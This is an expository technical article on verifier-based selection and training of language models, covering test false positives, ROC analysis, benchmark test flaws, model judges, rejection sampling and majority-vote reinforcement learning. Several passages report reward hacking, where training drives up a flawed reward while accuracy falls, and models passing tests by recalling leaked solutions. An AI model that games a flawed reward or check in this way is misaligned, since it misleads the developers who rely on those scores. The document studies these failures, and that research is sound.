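Weaker models produced more false positives. For many of them, even unlimited attempts filtered by the original tests would have been less accurate than a single attempt by GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models understand the tasks less well and write fragile programs that happen to satisfy a few tests. Part of the effect may follow more simply from the odds formula. Even if the tests accept the same share of every model's wrong programs, a weaker model submits more wrong programs for each right one, so a larger share of its accepted programs are wrong.

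The gap came largely from tasks with poor tests. Stroebl and colleagues excluded 28 MBPP+ tasks on which every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, mainly because of a bug in the extended tests. Selecting and judging programs with the same tests would have hidden all the false positives.

They also found that an accepted program was less likely to be right if it took more attempts to find. Each attempt at a task is independent of the earlier ones, so the decline comes from a change in the mix of tasks. The model solves easy tasks within a few attempts, so later acceptances come mostly from hard tasks, where more of the candidates are wrong.

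This can happen quickly, as in an example where half the tasks are easy and half are hard. The model's programs are right 80% of the time on the easy tasks and 5% of the time on the hard ones. The tests accept every right program and 5% of wrong ones.

| Attempt on which a program first passes | Share of those programs that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 94% |
| 2 | 81% |
| 3 | 64% |
| 5 | 52% |

If a wrong program does no more harm than no program, further attempts are still worthwhile, because some of the new programs that pass the tests are right. Stroebl and colleagues therefore gave 1 point for a right program, zero for finding no passing program, and a set penalty for a wrong program that passed the tests. With a penalty of c points, another attempt is worthwhile only when the chance that a passing program it finds is right exceeds c/(1 + c). With a penalty of 4 points, that chance must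 be above 80%, so in the example above sampling should stop after two attempts.

In Stroebl and colleagues' data, when the penalty for a mistake was set at 4, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four Llama and Code Llama models shown, even with computation treated as free. When the penalty was high enough, the best number was zero, because the model's output wasn't worth using even after the check. In some other settings the best number was much higher, especially for models whose false positives increased only gradually, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why the models differed. The exact numbers won't carry over, since the tasks are simple and the models old, but the stopping rule still applies, and it matters most for software in which a hidden bug can become a security hole.

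### The trade-off that sets the ceiling

When a verifier scores answers, raising the acceptance threshold rejects more wrong answers but also more right ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of right answers accepted, T, against the share of wrong answers accepted, F.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, proved that this curve and the model's own accuracy, π, are all that is needed to predict how well selection works on a given question. For filtering, the formulas are

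accuracy = Tπ / (Tπ + F(1 − π))

average number of draws = 1 / (Tπ + F(1 − π))

As the threshold rises, T and F both shrink toward zero, and accuracy depends on which shrinks faster. If some right answers get scores that no wrong answer ever reaches, accuracy can rise to 100%. Otherwise it approaches

sπ / (sπ + 1 − π)

where s is the slope of the curve at its starting point, F = 0. The slope measures how many times more often the very highest scores go to right answers than to wrong ones. Best-of-n approaches the same limit as n grows, so neither method can escape a verifier that gives its top scores to some wrong answers.

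The start of the curve affects results only when selection is strict, so tests with a few draws reveal little about it. Here are two invented verifiers that score answers as low, medium or high, for a model that is right 30% of the time:

| | Verifier X | Verifier Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers scored medium or high | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong answers scored medium or high | 30% | 30% |
| Right answers scored high | 45% | 45% |
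| Wrong answers scored high | 15% | 1% |
| Accuracy of best-of-2 | 43% | 45% |
| Accuracy when accepting medium or high | 56% | 56% |
| Accuracy when accepting only high | 56% | 95% |

The two verifiers look almost the same with two draws, but with many draws one leads to a right answer 56% of the time and the other 95%. Dorner and colleagues prove that results from small numbers of draws are usually compatible with both no further improvement and eventual perfect accuracy.

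The gain from a second draw has its own simple formula, which rearranges one of theirs:

gain from best-of-2 = π(1 − π)(2 × AUC − 1)

AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a random right answer outscores a random wrong one. This is the same as accuracy on ordinary pairs of one right and one wrong answer, so that accuracy exactly predicts the benefit of the second candidate, though it is a poor guide to the benefit at large n.

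Dorner and colleagues also found that, at the same average number of draws, filtering is at least as accurate as best-of-n if the ROC curve is concave, meaning that a higher score never indicates a lower chance of being right. Beirami and colleagues likewise concluded that stopping at the first good enough candidate gets more from a given amount of computation. A developer may still prefer best-of-n, because filtering takes an unpredictable number of draws and is harder to run in parallel. If the curve isn't concave, best-of-n can get worse as n grows, as it did with the continuous scores discussed earlier.

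They tested the theory with small Qwen and Llama models as both writers and judges. For a few GSM8K questions, they sampled 1,000 answers each, estimated every judge's ROC curve and closely predicted the accuracy of both filtering and best-of-n. On the full GSM8K and MATH-500 sets, filtering did better than best-of-n for the same number of draws, but the gap closed as the number grew. On GSM8K, judges with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters gave equal results with few draws, and the larger one did better only with more.

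*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) extends this approach by combining the ROC curve with a measure of the model's coverage, and derives exactly how far a sampling method falls short of the best possible one. Both papers treat the verifier's errors as fixed for a given question. In practice, both the errors and their remedies depend on the kind of verifier.

| Verifier | What it checks | Wrong answers that can pass | Right answers it may reject |
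|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Every step of a formal proof | None, though the formal statement may not match the intended one | Proofs that take too long to check |
| Answer match | The final answer | Right answers with faulty reasoning | Equivalent answers in an unexpected form |
| Unit tests | A program's behavior on chosen inputs | Programs that fail on other inputs | Programs that differ in details the task left open |
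| Trained scorer or model as judge | Signs of correctness that the model can recognize | Convincing mistakes | Correct answers that are badly written |

### Proofs and final answers

A proof checker such as Lean checks that every step of a proof written in a formal language follows from the rules. It accepts no invalid proofs, so it belongs in the last row of the strictness table, where every accepted answer is right, even one that a model writes only once in 200 attempts. Rarity then affects only how many attempts are needed. Stroebl and colleagues surveyed 20 papers that used verifiers and judged the verifier free of false positives in eight, all of which used proof checkers.

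Brown and colleagues used Lean to check proofs of 130 competition problems that others had already translated into its language. With enough attempts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct proved more of them than GPT-4o did in one attempt. Higher coverage meant more solved problems, unlike with MATH word problems, because Lean could pick out a valid proof among thousands of failures.

Lean checks a proof of a formal statement, which a person or a model has to translate from ordinary mathematical language. If the translation leaves out a condition, a valid proof may establish something other than what readers think. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes this translation as the main obstacle to using formal proofs more widely.

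The researchers studied the simpler check used by most mathematics benchmarks, which compares only the final answer with a reference. They had people read the solutions that passed, and counted as false positives those with missing steps, faulty logic, calculation errors or misunderstood concepts. False positives appeared with every model and benchmark they tried, including models specialized in mathematics. Choosing among more candidates with a reward model did not significantly reduce their frequency.

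Right answers reached through faulty reasoning affected coverage most, since one lucky solution is enough to count a problem as solved. Models were also poor at detecting the faulty reasoning, and even GPT-4o did poorly on a set of solutions that people had labeled. A bad derivation that passes the check may do no harm to a reader who needs only the number, but it is an error for one who wants to learn the method or publish the proof.

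### Unit tests

A wrong program can pass its unit tests because they cover only some inputs. Stroebl and colleagues examined ten such false positives by hand. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Others failed on an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs.

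Some tests give inconsistent results. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had test suites that could pass a program on one run and fail it on another. In two cases, programs that didn't put a set of items in a fixed order passed only when the order happened to match the expected one. Repeated sampling tests many candidates, so at least one is more likely to pass by chance.

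Tests can also reject correct solutions. Brown and colleagues ran the tests of CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems, on solutions that the collection lists as correct. For 35 of 122 problems, at least one of these solutions failed. Some problems allow several valid outputs but their tests accept only one, and some tests use inputs that the problem description rules out.

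The clearest case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 GitHub issues that was for a time the standard test of AI coding. OpenAI released it in 2024 after software engineers screened 1,699 problems, with three reviewers for each. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on it. At least six engineers had reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of those problems.

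In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imports a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the task, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. One task describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests cover two others that the same human patch had fixed. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

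Faults like these change which solutions pass. A model can pass a test that requires a name missing from the task description if it saw the human solution in its training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In its chain of thought for one of them, the model recalled which software version had introduced a parameter that the description didn't mention. For some tasks, all the leading models tested could reproduce the human fix or exact wording from the description. A filter that uses such tests favors familiarity with the original project over skill at fixing bugs.

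OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, and there may be more among those it didn't cover. That is still well above the 5% to 10% error rate that Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, now carries the label "Flawed".

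### Models as judges

Most questions have neither a formal proof nor a test suite, so developers often ask a model to judge the candidates. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge its own answers. The model wrote 200 solutions to each problem, then checked each solution many times, each time rewriting it as a theorem with supporting lemmas and looking for errors. A solution's score was the share of checks it passed. When the top three solutions scored within 5% of each other but gave different answers, the model compared them in pairs, 100 times per pair, and the procedure returned the solution with the most wins.

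| Correct answers | One attempt | Majority vote of 200 | Self-check, no comparisons | Self-check with comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (15 problems) | 1 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 457 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 104 | 118 | 125 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 94 | 97 |

On one AIME problem, 124 of the 200 solutions gave the same wrong answer and only one gave the right answer, so voting could not select it. The self-check scored the right solution at 98% and each solution with the most common wrong answer at 36% or less. According to the earlier table, finding an answer this rare requires a verifier that accepts far fewer than one in 200 wrong answers, at least on this problem.

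Zhao and colleagues found that, among questions with at least one right candidate, accuracy rose as the pool of candidates grew, even though a larger pool gives the judge more wrong answers to reject. They explain that a larger pool is more likely to include a right answer that is also well argued, and that good arguments are easier to verify. This kind of selection should therefore favor clear, complete solutions as well as correct ones.

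These results come from single runs of an old model, and AIME has only 15 problems. Zhao and colleagues also found that leading models of early 2025 were weak verifiers unless their prompts included instructions for checking. On MATH, where the judge gave high scores too freely, self-checking without the final comparisons did slightly worse than voting.

Comparing two solutions helps the judge because their disagreements show where to look for a mistake. *V1* (2026) bases its whole procedure on comparison. Comparing every pair among 200 candidates would take 19,900 comparisons, so it runs a tournament that mostly compares pairs the judge finds hard to separate. On programming, mathematics and medical questions, *V1* improved the accuracy of the selected answer by up to 10% over scoring each answer alone. Most of the gain remained when the judge was a smaller model than the writer. Training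 one model to both write and judge answers raised accuracy further.

A tournament, like any other ranking, produces a winner even if every candidate is wrong. A publisher who wants the option of returning nothing needs an absolute score for each answer. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, trained a small verifier to estimate each answer's chance of being right. The verifier processes the language model's internal representations of all the candidates' answers together, along with how many of them agree.

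A verifier is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it rates at 80% are right. Reading the candidates together made the verifier better calibrated than a version that read them one at a time, and raised best-of-64 accuracy on mathematics problems by up to 6% over strong alternatives. It judged 16 candidates in 0.006 seconds, compared with about 130 seconds for a method in which a language model writes out its verdict. The verifier could therefore check answers while the model solving the problem was still reasoning, and stop that model once an answer was rated highly enough.

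Kim and colleagues tested the method on answers from a model of 1.5 billion parameters, so its accuracy with much stronger models is unknown. Because it uses agreement as evidence, it could also accept a mistake that most of the candidates share, as voting can. Self-checking has a similar risk, because a model that misreads a question while answering it may misread it again while checking, and repeated checks by the same model will not fix that.

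### What a correct check ignores

A program can pass all its tests and still be unfit to publish. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified issues. Maintainers decide which changes enter a project's code. METR did not tell the four reviewers whether a person or a model had written each patch, and they gave a reason for each rejection.

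About half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests would not have been merged. This figure allows for inconsistency among the reviewers, who accepted only 68% of the human patches that the projects had merged years before. Their reasons for rejecting patches included poor style and failure to follow the project's standards, damage to other parts of the code, and failure to fix the original problem. Patches rejected for the last two reasons are false positives, whereas the tests were never meant to measure style or adherence to project standards.

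METR also examined patches that had failed the tests and found a valid one for only 1 of 27 issues. This doesn't necessarily contradict the faults that OpenAI reported, because the studies measured different things. OpenAI selected problems that a strong model often failed and checked whether the tests could reject a correct solution. METR checked whether particular failed patches were good enough to merge, which is a higher standard than working correctly.

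The newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may write more acceptable code. The agents also had only one attempt, while human developers normally revise their patches after a review. METR suspects that better prompts could fix many of the style problems.

When Stroebl and colleagues asked models to follow rules for naming, comments and length, programs that passed only the weaker tests broke the rules more often than correct programs did. Stricter tests would improve the average style a little by removing those programs. But the tests don't select for style among correct programs, so if a third of a model's correct programs are hard to read, a third of those that pass will be too. A developer can add an automatic check for naming or line length, but Stroebl and colleagues note that simplicity and modularity are harder to test. For those, a project still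 needs a person to read the code.

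## What does a model learn from training on selected outputs?

A model trained on selected outputs learns to write, in one sample, the kind of text that selection would have picked from many. It also learns the errors that selection missed and the habits that the selected texts share. Selection at inference doesn't change the model, so someone with a better scorer can still find a rare correct answer among its samples. Training changes the model's probabilities, which can make that answer common or almost eliminate it.

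### Training on accepted answers

Rejection sampling fine-tuning starts with a set of problems whose answers a program can check. A model writes several solutions to each problem, and the program discards those that fail the check. The developer then trains the same model, or a different and often smaller one, on the remaining solutions.

The training is ordinary next-token prediction. It adjusts the model's distribution, m, to make the accepted texts as probable as possible, which means minimizing

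average of −ln m(text) over accepted texts = KL(q, m) + constant

where q is the distribution of accepted texts. The constant doesn't depend on m, so the best fit is m = q. With enough data and a flexible enough model, one draw would then do the work of the whole filter. In the A, B, C example, with a verifier that accepts every right answer and 2% of wrong ones, the trained model would be right 72% of the time instead of 5%. It would also give answer A, the misreading, 20% of the time, because training treats an accepted wrong answer like any other example.

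Developers mainly want better answers to new problems, which the formula doesn't guarantee. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gave early evidence that the method could produce them. The researchers had a model with 6 billion parameters write reasoning for each question, trained the original model on the reasoning that reached the right answer, then repeated the process with the improved model. When the model failed a question, they showed it the right answer, asked for reasoning that led there, and removed the hint from the training example. This kept hard questions in the data, though a model that has been shown the answer may write a justification for it instead of a method for finding it. On a test of common sense, the trained model was about as accurate as a fine-tuned model 30 times larger.

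In *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to translation, using a learned score instead of the check. They generated one large batch of translations and trained on it several times, raising the score cutoff each time. For Llama 2, Meta's 2023 chat model, Touvron, Martin and colleagues kept the answer that a reward model scored highest for each prompt. Only the largest model generated candidates, and the smaller models trained on its selected answers. At first, each round used only answers from the latest model, and one round produced a model that was worse at writing rhymes. Later rounds therefore added the best answers from earlier rounds.

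The method is now one step in a longer process. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes how engineers first trained a model with reinforcement learning, then had it write several answers to each prompt. They kept correct answers and dropped reasoning that mixed languages or was hard to read, which left about 600,000 examples. They added about 200,000 examples of writing and other tasks, retrained the base model on all of these examples, and then applied more reinforcement learning. Smaller Qwen and Llama models trained on the same 800,000 examples also became much better at reasoning.

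### Distilling best-of-n

Best-of-16 needs 16 answers for every request. A developer can instead do this sampling once, for many prompts, and train the model to imitate the winners. By the same argument as for filtering, a model that fit the winners perfectly would produce each text in a single draw with the same probability as best-of-16.

Training only on winners wastes the other 15 candidates. Gui and colleagues also use the worst candidate. In their formula for how best-of-n changes the probability of a long text, the logarithms of the multipliers for the best and worst of n candidates differ on average by

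(n − 1) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 1))

The method trains the model on the winners and also pushes the gap between winner and loser toward a value determined by n, which is about 18 nats for n = 8. The target therefore needs no separate tuning.

Distillation can be repeated, and the values of n multiply. If each draw from a distilled model is as good as the best of n draws from the original, the best of m such draws is as good as the best of m × n draws from the original. Four rounds of best-of-2 therefore equal best-of-16. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) uses this property to reach a large n while drawing few candidates at a time. Google's report on its Gemma 3 models (2025) lists an improved version of BOND among its training methods.

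Because the candidate counts multiply, two rounds of selection can lead to reward hacking even if each would be safe alone. In the earlier example, where a scorer gives one answer in 1,000 an undeserved bonus, best-of-64 raised average quality by 2.2 standard deviations. If a developer distills best-of-64 into a model and a user then picks the best of 64 outputs with the same scorer, the effective number of candidates is 4,096, and the average gain falls to about 1.0 standard deviation.

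### Why easy problems dominate the data

A filter keeps more answers to problems that the model already solves. The table shows what happens with a perfect check and 16 attempts at each of three problems.

| Chance that one solution is right | Accepted solutions, on average | Chance that none is accepted | Attempts needed for 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12.8 | almost 0% | 50 |
| 5% | 0.8 | 44% | 800 |
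| 0.5% | 0.08 | 92% | 8,000 |

The easiest problem supplies 94% of the training examples. Best-of-n avoids this imbalance because it keeps one answer per prompt, but for hard prompts that answer is often wrong.

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DART-Math*, found the same pattern in MetaMathQA, a widely used dataset that GPT-3.5 helped generate. Part of the dataset was built by sampling new solutions to problems from the MATH benchmark. In that part, 51.1% of the problems at the hardest of five levels had no new solution. That level had the most problems in the original training set but accounted for only 10.5% of the generated solutions.

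A model could probably have solved many of the missing problems with more attempts. DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, a model with 7 billion parameters, solved over 90% of a sample of MATH test problems at least once in a little over 100 attempts. Tong and colleagues therefore gave harder problems more attempts, and tested two rules for doing so. Under the first, they sampled until each problem had 40 correct solutions. Under the second, they collected correct solutions in proportion to the model's failure rate on each problem, with at least one for every problem and up to 192 for the hardest. Both rules capped the number of attempts, so some problems still ended up with fewer correct solutions than intended. Each rule produced about 590,000 examples, and models trained on them were more accurate across six benchmarks than models trained on an equally large set from ordinary rejection sampling.

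When the check is imperfect, rebalancing can raise the share of accepted solutions that are wrong. Suppose the check in the table also accepted 2% of wrong solutions. With the same number of samples per problem, 95% of accepted solutions would be right. That would fall to 64% with the same number of accepted solutions per problem, because most of those for the hardest problem would be wrong. Tong and colleagues checked only final answers, not the reasoning. Their models still improved, so accepting faulty reasoning did not cancel the benefit on these tests, but a developer who wants sound explanations should check hard problems more strictly.

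More attempts also help less if they all start the same way. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) adds a new set of random vectors to the model's input for each attempt, which makes the first few tokens more varied. Sampling this way produced correct solutions to more of the hard problems, and training on those solutions improved the model's accuracy when it was run without the vectors.

Training on failed attempts can also help. In *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026) joined wrong solutions to a correct one, with a short prompt to reconsider after each failure. They included more wrong solutions as a problem's failure rate and number of different wrong answers increased. With 100,000 problems, Llama 3 8B reached 51.4% accuracy on MATH, compared with 48.5% using ordinary rejection sampling. Wrong solutions with different answers helped more than repeats of the most common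 mistake. The combined examples contain more text, which may explain part of the gain. Problems with no correct solution in 16 attempts were still excluded.

The 48.5% from ordinary rejection sampling is already higher than the 46.6% that the same base model reached with *DART-Math*'s 590,000 examples. Deng and colleagues used a broader set of problems and a newer model to write the solutions, so balance is only one influence on the result, and perhaps not the largest.

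### Training on majority answers

Where no answer key exists, a developer can treat the most common answer as correct. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, trained PaLM on its own reasoning chains that agreed with the majority, which raised its GSM8K accuracy from 74.4% to 82.1%. Test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *TTRL* (2025), extends this to continuous training on the questions a model has to answer. For each question, the model writes a group of solutions, and a program finds the most common final answer and assigns

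reward = 1 if a solution's answer matches the majority, and 0 otherwise

Training then raises the probability of solutions whose reward is above their group's average and lowers the probability of the rest. In the A, B, C example, the average reward is 0.7, so solutions that end in A score 0.3 above average, while those that end in B or C score 0.7 below it, even though C is the correct answer.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) show in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that, with a KL penalty of strength β and the reward held fixed, the best possible update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). A real update achieves only part of that increase, but the next vote starts from the new odds. If the original majority keeps winning and each update raises its share, that share approaches 100%. The table shows how the example changes when each round of training doubles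 the odds of A.

| Rounds of training | A (wrong) | B (wrong, but better) | C (right) | Chance of at least one C in 16 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 25% | 5% | 56% |
| 1 | 82% | 15% | 2.9% | 38% |
| 3 | 95% | 4% | 0.8% | 13% |
| 5 | 99% | 1% | 0.2% | 3% |

Voting at inference would also have returned the wrong answer, A, but a verifier could still have found the correct answer, C, among the discarded candidates. After five rounds of training, the verifier usually could not find C. Once every solution in a group agrees, they all receive the same reward and the model learns nothing more from that question. The same training is useful when C starts with the most votes, because it makes a single answer as reliable as the vote.

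Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, trace wrong labels to two causes. Either there are too few votes, or the model's most common answer is itself wrong, which more votes can't correct. They note that the model's outputs alone generally can't reveal the second problem.

Their experiments include a clear case of a model agreeing with itself on wrong answers. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. The share of solutions that gave the most common answer to a problem rose to nearly 100%, but almost none of those answers were right, and accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero. The rise in agreement matters more than the small drop in accuracy, because someone without the answer key would have mistaken that rise for progress.

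This was an extreme case. Across five small models and six benchmarks, the original TTRL method raised accuracy in 23 of 30 combinations, lowered it in four and collapsed in three. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved on all six benchmarks, rising from 6.1% to 17.4% on AIME 2025. But the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost much of its ability on a set of advanced mathematics questions, falling from 39.5% to 10.9%.

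Wang and colleagues propose a remedy that makes more cautious updates when the vote is close. It reached 45.3% on those mathematics questions and matched or beat the best existing method in 24 of the 30 combinations. It still collapsed on AIME 2025 with the smallest Qwen model, as expected for a method that relies on agreement in cases where the most common answer is wrong.

Checks from outside the model can change which answer wins the vote. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026), a language model translates each solution into a short program, runs it and compares the result with the solution's answer. Solutions that pass get extra votes. Training this way brought a small mathematics model to 20.8% accuracy on AIME 2024, compared with 15.8% for ordinary majority training. In the A, B, C example, each C would have to count as more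 than 14 votes to beat A, even if the check accepted only right answers. A modest bonus therefore corrects close votes, but a rare right answer needs a check with enough weight to override the majority.

### How far majority training scales

He et al. compared majority labels with true labels in longer runs. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on three contests. Early in training, majority labels did at least as well as true labels. The majority reward then kept rising while accuracy fell. Even after they tuned the settings for stability, training still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

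In runs of 600 steps each, training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while training on 512 or more led to reward hacking. He and colleagues suggest that a model can memorize answers to a few problems through small, local changes, whereas a large set changes its general behavior. In support, they found that the model trained on 32 problems had moved 0.057 nats from its starting point, about half as far as the model trained on 512. They recommend the method for adapting a model to a small set of questions but doubt that it can drive large-scale training.

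The time to collapse also differed between models. Llama-3.1-8B failed within 40 steps, while a Qwen model that had already trained on another model's reasoning stayed stable. He and colleagues found that models which lasted longer with majority labels later gained more from training with true ones. A short run without an answer key could therefore help a developer choose which model to train, while generating less than a fifth as many tokens.

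*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces the collapse to wrong labels. In tests on three Qwen3 models, the accuracy of the majority labels declined before performance dropped sharply. When the researchers used the answer key to leave out questions whose majority answer was wrong, training stayed stable. Their practical version trains a small classifier to predict which majority answers are unreliable, then obtains true labels for the questions where a correction would change the update most. With true labels for 20% of the questions, it closed much of the gap to training with a full answer key. An earlier experiment showed that the choice of questions mattered, because correcting a random selection did not prevent collapse.

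### Why wrong labels can still help

He and colleagues also trained a model on 32 problems for which nearly all the initial majority answers were wrong. The labels stayed wrong, but the model's accuracy on two separate contests improved, which the account so far can't explain.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* based on how training combines problems. Each problem contributes a gradient, a direction for changing the model's parameters, and the gradients from a whole batch are added to make one update. In their measurements, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, so a wrong label had little effect even on its own problem.

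What matters is whether the errors point the same way. A hundred equal errors in unrelated directions add up to about ten times one error, while a hundred in the same direction add up to a hundred times one error. Wilson and colleagues turn this into a formula for the misdirected part of an update relative to the update that true labels would give. If the errors are as large as the individual true gradients, it is

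ratio² = ε × (1 + (εB − 1) × ρₑ) / (1 + (B − 1) × ρ)

where B is the number of problems, ε is the share with wrong labels, and ρₑ and ρ measure how far the errors and the true gradients share a direction. With 40% wrong labels and ρ = 0.02, unrelated errors give a ratio of 0.26 for 256 problems and 0.09 for 2,560. If the errors are as aligned as the true gradients, the ratios are 0.45 and 0.41, and no batch size brings the ratio below 0.40.

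Wilson and colleagues tested five models with up to 8 billion parameters and found that errors from majority labels were no more aligned than random rewards would be. The average update from majority labels pointed in the same direction as the update from true labels, within measurement precision. When they flipped 20% of the true labels at random, the direction stayed intact, but flipping 20% according to solution length reduced the update's cosine with the true direction to 0.29, where 1 is a perfect match.

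They also trained Qwen3-4B-Base with each kind of label. The model's majority answer was initially wrong on 66 hard test problems. After 20 steps of training on other problems with majority labels, it was correct on 13 of them, about three times as many as expected from drawing new samples. Training on majority labels can therefore correct a wrong majority answer on one problem through what the model learns from others, an effect that analyzing each problem separately would miss.

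True labels still led to a better model. On 500 mathematics problems, training on majority labels raised the accuracy of a single answer by 23.7 percentage points, while training on true labels raised it by 26.2. The accuracy of a 64-answer vote rose by only 2.6 points with majority labels, but by 9.9 with true labels. Training on its own votes mostly taught the model to give in a single try an answer that a vote could already have found.

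Errors can largely cancel within one update and training can still collapse over a thousand updates. Wilson and colleagues analyzed 20 steps, less than one pass through their 29,000 training problems, and found that errors from successive steps already added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. They expect more trouble when training repeats the same problems. That is consistent with the longer runs, which collapsed after several passes, but not with He and colleagues' model, which stayed stable while it trained on the same 32 problems hundreds of times. No single theory yet explains both results.

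### Does training add ability or only sharpen it?

Training on checked answers makes correct answers more frequent, but researchers disagree about whether it also lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. Filtering alone can't do this, because it only reweights texts the model already writes. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) call training a model on its own preferred outputs "sharpening". It moves probability toward good answers so that users needn't search for them at inference. They prove that fine-tuning on the best of many samples is close to the most efficient way to do this when the original model writes good answers often enough. Reinforcement learning can work with a model that writes good answers less often at first, because the model keeps exploring as it improves.

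Coverage with many attempts is the usual test. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The trained models solved more problems in one attempt, but with enough attempts the originals caught up and often solved more. Two problems are enough to show how this can happen:

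| | Right on problem 1 | Right on problem 2 | Average, one attempt | Average coverage, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After training | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that standard training gets stuck when every attempt at a problem is wrong, because there is no successful solution to reinforce. The problems that most require a new method therefore provide no signal. Training that favors frequent solutions can also eliminate rare ones. The paper argues that a model needs outside structure, such as a curriculum, before it can learn from rewards on these problems.

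Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) replied in *ProRL* that earlier training runs had been too short and narrow. They trained a small model for longer on more kinds of task, and it solved some problems that the original failed in every attempt. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) questioned the test itself in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. When they counted a problem as solved only if the reasoning was also sound, the trained model stayed ahead on recent AIME contests, even with many attempts per problem. Lucky answers matter on this test because every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would get the right answer to 23% of the problems within 256 attempts.

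In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested a stronger version of the sharpening claim, that training only amplifies the texts that were already most probable under the original model. Reinforcement learning had raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They tried to get the same gain from the original model by sampling from its distribution raised to the fourth power, which favors probable texts without using any information about correctness. This helped a little on easier problems but brought no consistent gain on AIME. The sampling method is approximate and left more answers unfinished or repetitive, so the sharpened distribution may not be the only reason it failed.

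Using a few tokens from the trained model worked much better. At each step, a program compared the two models' most probable tokens. Where they differed, at about 4% of positions, it used the trained model's token, and elsewhere it sampled from the original model. Accuracy rose to 18.4%, which recovered 90% of the gain from training. Using the original model's own top token at those positions recovered much less, so the trained model's tokens carried information that the original's token rankings lacked.

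The mixture also kept more of the original model's variety. It solved 67.5% of the problems in 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model, which suggests that training had suppressed some useful solutions. The mixture had to run both models at every step, so the two methods used different amounts of computation for the same number of attempts.

These results count against the idea that training merely amplifies the most probable text. They are compatible with the weaker claim of Yue and colleagues, since the original model could still have made the same few choices by chance. The disagreement partly depends on what counts as an ability. A language model gives almost every text at least a tiny probability, so in principle it can already produce a solution it would write once in a billion attempts. If training raises that rate to one in ten, calling the change mere sharpening is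 mathematically correct but misleading to anyone who uses the model. Tests with 256 attempts can't distinguish a one-in-a-billion solution from an impossible one. Most of these experiments also used small models and short training runs.

### Traits that training passes on

Training with a check for correct answers can also change how a model writes. Zhang and colleagues found that training a Qwen model this way cut the average number of different openings in 16 answers from 15.6 to 3.2. The trained model typically began with some form of "Alright, I have this problem". Its answers were about twice as long as before and used the word "Wait" 5.7 times each, up from 0.3. Making the original model begin with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain from training, apparently because that opening led it to reason more productively.

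Wilson and colleagues' analysis suggests that the unwanted traits most likely to persist are those the scorer favors on every prompt. Mistakes specific to one problem tend to cancel out across problems, but a preference for long or confident answers pushes the model the same way each time. When they rewarded length alone, the update pointed partly away from the one that true labels would give. Training on a biased scorer's selections can therefore turn a slight preference into a consistent tendency that appears even without selection.

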